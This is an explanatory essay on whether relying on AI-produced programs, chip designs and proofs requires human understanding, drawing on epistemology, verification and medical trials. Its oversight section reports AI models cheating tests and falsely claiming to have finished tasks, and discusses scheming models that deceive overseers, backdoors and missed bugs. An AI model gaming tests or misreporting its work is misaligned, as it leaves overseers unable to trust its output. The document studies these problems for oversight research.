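# Whether trusting what AI produces requires that humans understand it

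## Trust, understanding and the kinds of evidence about an artefact

AI systems now write computer programs, lay out circuits and produce mathematical proofs, and people rely on some that nobody has read in full. These are all artefacts, meaning things made for a purpose, and so is a trained AI model. The question of whether people can justifiably rely on an artefact they do not understand is older than AI. Work on it ranges from the philosophy of computer simulation to the engineering of sorting routines.

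Suppose an AI system writes a payroll program that produces correct payslips for two years, yet nobody at the firm can explain how it calculates overtime. Or suppose a search algorithm designs a radio chip with metal shapes that appear in no textbook, and the chip meets its targets on the test bench, but its engineers cannot say why. In a real case from November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI company Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code. A checking program accepted it, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could digest it. The program, the chip and the proof all work as far as anyone can tell. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as good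 grounds for relying on them and what it would mean to understand them.

### Warranted trust

Trust in an artefact is warranted when the available evidence justifies relying on it for a stated purpose, whether or not anyone feels confident. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust. They imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if somebody quietly degraded the model's predictions, this user's trust would not change. The paper calls such trust unwarranted even when the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

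Jacovi and Miller define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. That is hard to apply from the outside, because an observer would already have to know whether the system is trustworthy. Defining warranted trust in terms of evidence keeps the useful part of their test, which is whether the evidence would have been different if the artefact had been bad. The drawback is that trust can be warranted even when the artefact fails. A hospital that relies on a thoroughly tested steriliser, for example, is justified in doing so even on the day the steriliser fails.

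People's reliance on an artefact is, by itself, little evidence that the artefact is trustworthy. Employees rely on the payroll program because the firm has no other. Trust in the maker is also different from trust in the artefact, since a firm with a good reputation can ship a bad release. The maker's past work is evidence about a new artefact, but only to the extent that the new task resembles the old ones. This is equally true when the maker is an AI system.

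Trust always has a purpose and a level of stakes. Jacovi and Miller hold that anyone who speaks of trusting an AI system must state the "contract", the behaviour the user expects the system to maintain. Their example is a medical classifier that does well on samples like those it learned from and badly on others. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that trust involves deciding to accept an output and act on it, so people with the same information but different interests and aversion to risk will decide differently. Suppose two customers use the same program to sort three numbers. One uses it to order the top scores in a game. The other uses it in an aircraft to sort three airspeed readings, so that the controls can use the middle one and ignore a faulty sensor. The second customer may need much stronger evidence than the first before trusting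 the program.

### What there is to understand, and who has to understand it

A real program of this kind came from AlphaDev, an AI system that DeepMind trained by trial and reward to build short sorting routines from basic processor instructions. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, report that its routine for sorting three numbers takes 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. A person might understand any of four things about this routine.

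One is the routine's specification, which states what the routine is for. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) specifies that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input.

One can also understand the routine's mechanism, which means grasping how its parts produce its behaviour well enough to say what would happen if a part changed. Call the inputs A, B and C. An early step compares B and C and swaps them if C is smaller. The human version later computes the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result because C can no longer be smaller than B. Someone who understands this can say that, without the early comparison, AlphaDev's version would fail whenever C was the smallest.

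A person may also understand why the routine has this design. AlphaDev left no explanation, but it was rewarded for correct outputs and for short or fast programs, and the shortcut saves an instruction. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) recounts how the researchers reverse-engineered the routines afterwards, and describes the shortcut as something that "looks like a mistake". Finally, a person may understand how somebody checked the routine. DeepMind's team ran each candidate on a set of test sequences and compared the outputs with the right answers.

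A person can easily have one of these without the others. A programmer who calls a library's sorting function usually knows only its specification. An auditor may know in detail how the tests went without knowing how the code works. When people complain that nobody understands an artefact, they generally mean its mechanism. Páez makes a related distinction between understanding why a model gave a particular output and "objectual" understanding, a grasp of the inner workings of the whole system.

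It also matters who has to understand the artefact. If every user had to understand an artefact before trusting it, almost no trust in technology would be warranted. AlphaDev's routines are now in a standard library for the programming language C++ that several million people use, by the count of Mankowitz and colleagues, and very few of them can have studied the instructions. It is more plausible to require that some member of the community understand the artefact and that the others be able to rely on that person. AlphaDev's routine meets this requirement, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not when it was released, because no human yet fully understood it, as the mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The weakest requirement is that somebody could in principle come to understand the artefact,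 and how weak that is depends on what "in principle" allows.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers call the lack of such knowledge epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) distinguished a weak form from a strong one. A process is weakly opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. In the strong form, which he called essential opacity, the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Study may remove weak opacity but not essential opacity. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque because no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

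Whether a process is essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means. A person could, without contradiction, read any finite program, however long, so if only contradictions counted as impossible, essential opacity would hardly ever occur. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, therefore define impossibility by what human beings can do with finite time and finite minds. They also distinguish two kinds of failure. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too quickly, or may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. A published proof of enormous length is opaque only in the second way. Which steps are relevant also depends on the person. On their account, someone who already knows how an adding circuit works may take its result as given and need not follow the electrons each time.

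*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that what people can do about opacity depends on its cause. Disclosure solves the problem when the cause is a trade secret, and training solves it when the cause is ignorance of programming, but neither helps much when the cause is sheer size.

Both of Humphreys's definitions use a severe standard, knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. Understanding the mechanism requires less. Programmers may know a large program well enough to predict what a given change would do, even if the program is opaque to each of them. Opacity alone also does not settle whether trust is justified. The inference from "nobody can follow every step" to "nobody is justified in believing the result" requires the further premise that justification depends on following the steps. Durán and Formanek reject that premise in favour of computational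 reliabilism, the view that the reliability of a process can justify belief in its results.

### What it means to call understanding necessary

The disputed premise is that trust in any artefact, for any purpose, is warranted only if someone understands how the artefact works. This makes understanding necessary for warranted trust but not sufficient, since an engineer can understand a bridge and know for that reason that it will fall.

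Because the claim covers every artefact, one sound counterexample refutes it. In that example, trust must be warranted and understanding must be missing, and a defender of the claim can dispute either. A defender can also narrow the claim, as a small dispute over AlphaDev's sorting routine illustrates. DeepMind's team had written that a brute-force search proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, replied with a 14-instruction program. That program contains a loop, so DeepMind's claim could be narrowed to programs without jumps, but Neri also gave a 15-instruction program that has no jumps and looks up the right positions in a small table. DeepMind's claim holds if it covers only programs that move, compare and conditionally move numbers. Ullrich and Hack searched those programs and found a minimum of 11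 instructions once the numbers are loaded, and loading and storing three numbers adds six, for a total of 17.

The claim that trust requires understanding can be narrowed in the same way. Someone may accept that nobody needs to understand a sorting routine, but still hold that somebody must understand any artefact whose specification is too vague to test against. That is a good position as long as there is a reason why these artefacts are different. If all they have in common is that no one has yet found a counterexample among them, the claim has become empty.

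### Four kinds of evidence about one small program

Evidence that the three-number program in the aircraft works can come from reading it, running it, a formal proof or its history. Only reading it inherently requires a person to understand how it works. So anyone who thinks trust requires understanding must hold that no amount of the other three kinds of evidence is enough without understanding.

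A competent programmer can follow 17 instructions by hand and say what they will do to any input, but may make mistakes in doing so. Schmitt and Ulbrich's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* proved that one of Java's standard sorting routines was correct, but found that a comment in its source code gave a false loop invariant, a condition that is supposed to hold on every pass through a loop. A reader who believed the comment would have misunderstood the program, even though the program worked.

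Behavioural validation means running the program on chosen inputs without looking inside it. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, so an obvious test is to try all six. If each number occupies 32 bits, there are 2^96 possible inputs, about 8 × 10^28, and a machine doing a billion runs a second would need about two and a half trillion years to try them all. Ullrich and Hack argue that six runs can nevertheless stand for the rest if the program contains no constants and only compares and moves its inputs, since such a program treats 10, 200 and 3,000 exactly as it treats 1, 2 and 3. But the runs can't show that the program meets these conditions, so someone has to read its instructions to find out.

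The argument also has a gap where numbers are equal. Ullrich and Hack set ties aside because the order of equal elements does not matter, but a program can still mishandle them. Suppose a routine counts, for each number, how many of the others are smaller, and writes the number into the corresponding place (first if none is smaller, second if one is, third if two are). It passes on all six orders of three different numbers. Given 200, 250, 200, however, it writes both 200s into first place and the 250 into third. Nothing overwrites the 250 that was already in second place, so the output is 200, 250, 250. If these are readings from three airspeed sensors and the 250 is faulty, the controls receive the faulty reading as the middle value, even though the other two sensors agree. With ties there are 13 patterns to try, the number that Neri used in his speed comparisons, and this routine fails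 on two of them. Behavioural validation does not establish what a program does on untried inputs unless some fact about the program's construction connects them to the inputs that were tried.

Formal verification replaces the sample with a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. sorting.cr.yp.to (2026), the documentation of a verification tool for sorting programs, describes programs whose only operations take the smaller or the larger of two numbers. Such a program sorts every array correctly if and only if it sorts every array of zeros and ones, so a program that sorts three numbers needs only eight tests. Suppose it wrongly put 27 before 18. If every input number of 27 or more were replaced with a 1 and every smaller number with a 0, no two numbers would reverse their order. Each operation would therefore produce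 the 0 or 1 that replaces its original result, and the output would have a 1 before a 0. Any failure would thus show up in at least one of the eight tests. As Ullrich and Hack note, this argument fails for programs that compare and move numbers in separate instructions, so it does not apply to AlphaDev's routine.

A proof of this kind does not show that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting program required ascending order but not the same elements as the input, a program that always wrote 0, 0, 0 would pass. The proof also does not show that the rest of the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the check to mean what people take it to mean, including the checking program and the hardware.

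Finally, the program may have a track record of years of use without complaint. Use supplies realistic inputs in quantities that no tester could match, but nobody chooses them, so a track record cannot rule out failures on inputs that have not yet come up, or failures that nobody noticed. TimSort was the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, running on billions of computers and phones, when de Gouw and de Boer set out to prove it correct. They could not, because the routine had a bug, which was already present in the Python version.

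## The argument that oversight requires understanding

Suppose the payroll program that has produced correct payslips for two years also contains a few lines that e-mail everyone's bank details to a stranger every 29 February. No payslip would show this, and two years can easily pass without a 29 February. Someone who read the program and understood it would find the lines. Cases like this are the main reason for thinking that people cannot oversee an artefact unless they understand how it works. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

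1. To oversee an artefact is to be justified in believing that it does what people want and nothing seriously unwanted.
2. An artefact made by an AI system may have unwanted properties that its tested behaviour does not show.
3. Only understanding how the artefact works can reveal or exclude such properties.
4. So oversight requires understanding.

Oversight in this sense demands more than warranted trust, which is always trust for a stated purpose. The firm may be justified in trusting the program to calculate pay even if the program leaks bank details, because the leak does not make the pay wrong. An overseer also has to worry about harms that nobody thought to mention.

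The argument is plausible only if excluding a property means showing that it is improbable enough for what is at stake. If excluding it required certainty, understanding would not be enough either, because even a careful reader can overlook a line. But under the weaker standard, other kinds of evidence might also be enough.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI-made artefacts can have hidden faults. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding output that scores well, which also rewards test gaming (passing a test by exploiting how it is scored). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that two AI companies published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Most real tasks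 are possible, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary programs contain hidden faults. Such faults can also arise without malicious intent. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this behaviour comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and doubts that it is intentional sabotage.

### Who has held it

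Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is about AI systems far more capable than people. *AGI Ruin*, which he first published in 2022 and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts, lists dangers from artificial general intelligence. He argues that people cannot inspect such a system's output, such as a plan or design, and tell whether its consequences will be good. If they could work out all the output's effects in advance, the system would be much weaker than humans in that field. He also argues that watching the system's behaviour would not help, because it could choose its visible behaviour to deceive them.

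Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they do not know. But they could feel the cold air, so they would be justified in believing that the machine cools a room. They could not tell from the design whether it also does something harmful, such as leaking a poisonous gas. The example therefore supports the argument for unwanted properties, but people can often confirm the wanted ones without understanding the design.

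His conclusion is also bleaker than the argument's. He thinks that if an output were powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, people could not check it first, and he does not recommend that they study the outputs until they understand them.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) imagined a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user intended or was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. The team asked whether a supervisor who is bad at a task can still train a more capable system to do it well, and tested this with a small AI model as the supervisor.

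The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, where it made some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels and, for comparison, on correct ones. If the small model scored 60%, and the larger model scored 90% with correct labels and 75% with flawed ones, the flawed labels would have recovered half of the 30-point gap between the small model and the correctly trained larger one. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident answers. The results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

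So a supervisor can get a system to do better work than the supervisor could. But the researchers needed the correct answers to know that the work was better. Someone with a million lines of unread code has no such answers, so although the method might produce good code, they would need another way to find out whether it had.

Among recent writers, Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute come closest to defending the argument. They examine a plan to have AI systems do safety research and help judge whether the next system is safe to release. They argue that this research may contain serious errors that reviewers miss, even if no system is scheming (covertly pursuing its own objective). Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some errors may be unlike those humans make. For example, an AI system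 running a test might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some safety arguments may also rely on concepts that no person can understand. In most fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but here a mistake might go unnoticed until a dangerous system has been released.

Yet Bowkis and colleagues do not propose that people should understand all of this research. One remedy they consider is to train AI systems on related tasks that people can check, and rely on good performance carrying over to tasks they can't. Another is to break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. Both have unsolved problems, but if either worked, people could rely on research that none of them understood as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues therefore share the worry about hidden errors, but they are not committed to the claim that only understanding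 can remove it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking an artefact is much easier than making it, people may be able to oversee systems that can do things they cannot. Jan Leike gave this as one of his reasons for believing that AI could safely take over much of the research on AI safety, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (Wei) gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle takes a long time to solve but a proposed solution is trivial to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

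Leike thinks the same is true of sports, smartphones, employees and academic research. His best example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That rate is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (both accepting one paper in 16 and both rejecting nine in 16). The committees may also have agreed on wrong decisions, since reviewers can make the same mistakes. Still, they agreed more often than chance would predict, with about a hundredth of the effort that the writing took.

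Producing can also be easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as a single instruction to print "hello", but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. Leike gives his own examples. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

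These examples may not matter much in practice, because nobody has to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This approach works well if the maker is cooperative or merely careless, but less well if the maker wants to deceive the customer or if training has favoured whatever looks right, since the program may then seem obviously fine when it isn't. It may also require the customer to refuse the best program available.

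In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes having a second AI model look for hidden faults. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. This is probably the best case for the optimists, because it lets people catch faults that they would never have found. But if the second model reports nothing, people have no specific bug to check. The program may have no faults, or the model may have missed them or found them and not reported them.

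Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding a fault in a program and showing that it has no serious fault. One example is enough for the first, but the second requires a claim about everything the program might ever do, and an overseer needs to be justified in believing that claim. Wei says that writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team many years, while checking that the site works properly is quick. That is true of checking that the photos load, but not of checking that the site never leaks a password.

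Leike concedes that if code might be dangerous to run, people have to review it before they can see what it does, and he thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw. He also notes that someone can plant a backdoor (a secret weakness) in an AI model just by controlling the randomness used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it in the training code. This shows how hard checking can be, but it also counts against relying on a reader, who may understand every line and still not know what to look for.

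How well people can judge an output also depends on its subject. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, which for him includes biology and mathematics, they can use experiments or formal methods, and their record is fairly good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

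A single project can involve more than one of these. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that devised ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models. The researchers measured each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect score. The best method against deception also held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. People can see that a score has risen without understanding why the method works. It is much harder to tell whether a higher score means that the model will be less deceptive in situations nobody tested, and people have to settle that partly by argument.

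### Excluding a fault without reading the program

People can rule out an unwanted property of an artefact without understanding how it works. If a firm runs its payroll program on a computer with no network connection, the program cannot e-mail anyone's bank details, whatever its code contains. A machine-checked proof can sometimes rule out an unwanted property too, and tests can show that some failures are improbable.

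Somebody still has to understand computers and networks, as a defender might reply, but that is different from understanding the payroll program. If any relevant knowledge counted as understanding the program, the claim that oversight requires understanding would be trivially true and would no longer give anyone a reason to read the code.

Evidence about the maker can help as well. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. People usually do some of both. Carlsmith imagines an employer whose code reviews would catch an innocent mistake but not a bug that an employee had deliberately hidden. If the employer also has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, the reviews may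 be enough.

For an AI system, such evidence might come from studying how its performance carries over from tasks that people can check to harder ones. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train the system on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. Success there is some evidence that it will also do well on the hardest problems. Carlsmith accepts that this fails if the system is scheming, because it could behave well wherever it expects people to check. He suggests that tools for examining a system's internal workings might show what it is trying to do. People would then need to understand something about the system, but not necessarily what it produces.

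A firm can block only the harms it has thought of. Disconnecting the computer that runs a payroll program does not reveal that the program will underpay the first employee whose surname contains an apostrophe. Reading the code might reveal this, even if nobody had thought to check for apostrophes. The argument is therefore weak for artefacts whose possible harms people can list and block one by one, and stronger for those with many possible harms that nobody can list in advance. Even then, it supports reading the artefact as a valuable check but does not show that reading is necessary.

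### How well people judge their own understanding

Reading is only useful if readers can tell whether they have understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as a can opener, a sewing machine and a photocopier. The students then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them how little they knew. According to Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), people overestimated their knowledge more for explanations than for many other kinds of knowledge, including facts, procedures and stories.

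Spinellis thinks this could make AI-written code particularly hard to review. Programmers usually can't change unfamiliar code by hand until they understand it. But a reviewer of AI-written code receives a finished change that has already passed the automated tests, and can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. AI-written code also often looks plausible when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments involved students and everyday devices, and Spinellis gives no measurements of programmers reviewing code.

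The experiments show that feeling one understands something is poor evidence that one does, not that understanding is useless. A firm could get better evidence by asking its reviewer to predict what the payroll program would do if a particular line were changed, then making the change and running it. This would be a good test of whether the reviewer understands the mechanism. But the firm would be judging that understanding by the program's behaviour, and only for the lines it changed, so it would still have to trust the reviewer about the rest.

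Real understanding of a mechanism can also fail to reveal the harm it causes. Engineers knew how refrigerators worked for decades before chemists realised in the 1970s that some of the gases used in them could destroy the ozone layer. The harm came from what the gases did in the upper atmosphere, so studying the compressor would not have revealed it. Yudkowsky similarly writes in MIRI's list that an AI system's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their effects.

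People may also understand every piece of evidence and still combine the pieces badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If each paper has a one in five chance of being misleading and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same assumption, which has a one in five chance of being false, the chance is still one in five. A reviewer could understand each paper perfectly without noticing the shared assumption.

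### Artefacts that no single person understands

People oversee airliners and large operating systems even though no single person fully understands either, so an overseer does not need to understand the whole artefact. The philosopher John Hardwig described the same situation in science in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have obtained the result alone. He argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reasons to think someone else has it.

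Defenders can reply that someone once understood each part of the airliner and could answer questions about it. This is a much weaker requirement than one person understanding everything, but an AI-written program may not meet even this one. For example, perhaps nobody has ever understood how the payroll program calculates overtime.

The reply is partly right, but it overstates how orderly human engineering is. Firms go on using code long after the engineers who wrote it have left. Two people may each understand one part of a program while nobody understands how the parts interact. The firm could also question the AI model that wrote the program, and the model may well give a clear and detailed answer. But Burns and colleagues thought people would be unable to judge whether a model answers such questions honestly.

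Asking someone helps only if there is reason to believe the answer. An airline manager who asks an engineer about a wing usually cannot check the explanation, so the manager relies on evidence that the engineer is competent and honest, such as training, past work and colleagues who would notice a false answer. Part of the reason for trusting the wing is also that the manufacturer has loaded one like it well beyond anything expected in flight, and the result of that test does not depend on anyone's explanation. This weakens the objection that the chain of trust has to end with somebody who understands the wing. If people had equally good evidence about an AI system's competence and honesty, they could rely on its answers as the manager relies on the engineer's, but for now they know far more about how engineers go wrong than about how AI systems do.

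## The argument that reliability is enough

Most people recognise a friend's face at once but cannot say how. They are still justified in believing the friend is there, because they are nearly always right about such things. Those who think people can rely on what AI produces without understanding it apply the same standard to machines.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory of justification, process reliabilism, on this idea in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Sight in good light and careful arithmetic are such processes, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to say anything about it. The process can sometimes fail, but a single success does not make it reliable. In a passage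 that Durán and Formanek quote, Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck.

If this is right, and some processes that nobody understands are reliable, then people can be justified in believing results that nobody can explain. The hard part is saying what shows that a process is reliable, and whether anyone has to know that it is.

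### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, but they think much of it applies to other uses of computers. Unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to give reasons for thinking their methods of checking are reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, so someone has to check the generator, and then check whatever they used to check it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

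They list four sources of evidence, and the firm with the AI-written payroll program could use all of them. The first is verification and validation. Verification here means checking, with or without a formal proof, that a program correctly carries out the mathematics it is based on, and validation means comparing its results with the world. The firm could check the program's calculations against the written pay rules, and its payslips against what employees were owed.

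Robustness analysis means checking whether different models of the same thing agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second estimated the share of people affected to be 5% to 10% higher. The firm could similarly have two other AI systems write payroll programs from the same rules, then compare the payslips. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the payslips were correct if all three systems had learned the same misreading of the overtime rule.

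The firm can also look at the past successes and failures of this program and the methods behind it. Finally, it can use expert knowledge. An experienced payroll clerk who knew nothing about the code would notice if a part-time cleaner was about to receive £40,000 for a month's work. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source for most simulations, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

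With all this evidence, the firm would have good reason to believe next month's payslips, but it would not have good reason to rule out a hidden leak of bank details. Computational reliabilism is much more convincing as a theory of when to believe a result than as a theory of oversight.

### When accuracy is not enough

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means guessing. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to chance in training.

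Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that this network did not justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. He now divides evidence of reliability into three types: technical performance, connection with established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by a wider community through debate, testing and replication. The network had only the first type. It used no theory or evidence about crime apart from the labels on the photographs. Durán also says that reliability is a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including those that have not come up, and not just a track record.

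That last point may be enough to reject the network. Suppose it were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so more than four in five of those it flagged would be innocent. A reliabilist can therefore object that the test used the wrong mix of people. Knowledge of the subject still helps people see where a good score might mislead them.

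Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define reliability for a particular task and extend the theory to people working with AI systems. An unreliable system can then be part of a more reliable team. In one of their examples, a mathematics student uses a chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. The student checks its working against textbooks and tries unusual cases.

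Humphreys objected that counting correct results ignores how bad the wrong ones are. A face recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then misidentify one innocent person, who goes to prison, yet its success rate would hardly change. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that people should find out whether such an error recurs under the same conditions, since a single error may have been bad luck. If it recurs, they can suspend their trust in the program under those conditions, such as when faces are masked, and keep trusting it elsewhere. This helps diagnose the program, but only after the harm is done. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) proposes a more useful answer, which is to demand a higher success rate when errors are more serious.

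Durán's main example of a reliable system is one the company BenevolentAI built to search biomedical data. In 2020 researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán points to the system's proven search method, the medical knowledge built into it and the debate that followed, in which other researchers warned that the drug could expose some patients to other infections. But the best evidence for using baricitinib came from trials. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which reported in 2022, 12% of the patients assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. Those figures would be just as good a reason to use the drug however researchers had chosen it.

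### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The ethicist Alex John London used medicine as a model for trusting AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019). He pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and confirm its accuracy by experiment.

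For example, doctors in the mid-1940s treated tuberculosis with streptomycin, an antibiotic isolated in 1943, before biologists knew how it worked. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial that randomly assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, four patients in the first group and 14 in the second had died. Biologists did not establish until the 1960s that the drug binds to the ribosome, the part of the bacterium that builds proteins, and makes it misread genetic instructions.

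The trial provided a comparison instead of an explanation. Some patients with tuberculosis recover anyway, so recoveries among treated patients prove little on their own. Because the patients were divided at random, the untreated group showed roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the drug. Doctors could not have worked out how many lives streptomycin would save from an explanation of the ribosome.

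However, the trial could not show that the benefit would last. In many patients the bacteria became resistant, and after five years 32 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 35 of the 52 others. Researchers discovered this by following the patients for longer, and found in further trials that a second drug delayed resistance. They still did not need to know about the ribosome, but they did have a rough understanding of how streptomycin worked. They knew that it killed the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, so they knew what to look for when it stopped working.

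The analogy between drugs and AI is good for artefacts that do the same job repeatedly under similar conditions, when the average benefit is what matters. It is weaker for a program in which one rare fault could be disastrous, because a trial with 107 patients provides little evidence about an effect that occurs once in a million. Training can also reward AI systems for gaming tests, which drugs cannot learn to do.

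### Norman's clairvoyance

Goldman's theory has a consequence that many philosophers reject. In "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he has no other evidence for this. On a simple version of reliabilism, his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought Norman was irrational to hold the belief, because as far as Norman could tell, it was only a hunch.

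Goldman later replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would have noticed some sign of it. That seems right, but it means Norman has to consider his evidence as well as have a reliable power. A firm that installs an AI-written payroll program without testing it is in a similar position. Even if the program happens to be flawless, the firm's trust is unwarranted, because the firm would have had the same evidence if the program were full of mistakes.

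Now suppose Norman writes down 200 hunches about where the President is, checks them against the newspapers and finds that 198 were right. He still has no idea how he does it, but he has a good reason to believe the next one. So a track record that the user knows about answers BonJour's case. The case shows that people need a reason to trust a source, but not that they need to understand it.

This answer changes the theory, because Norman is now justified by his evidence of reliability rather than by reliability alone. Schmidt and Blatt accept this, and argue that a theory meant to guide people's decisions has to require reasons they can give, because nobody can simply see which systems are reliable. The diary also depends on the newspapers, since its 200 entries would be no evidence of reliability if nobody could find out where the President had been. Likewise, AI-made artefacts that nobody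 can check provide no evidence that the AI is reliable.

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado makes a different objection to relying on accuracy. In the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, he argues that being able to quickly train pigeons to detect cancerous masses on X-rays is no excuse for getting rid of radiologists. That is true, and the pigeons would not notice if a scan belonged to a different patient. But if their record were good enough, their verdicts would still be real evidence about whether the scan shows a mass.

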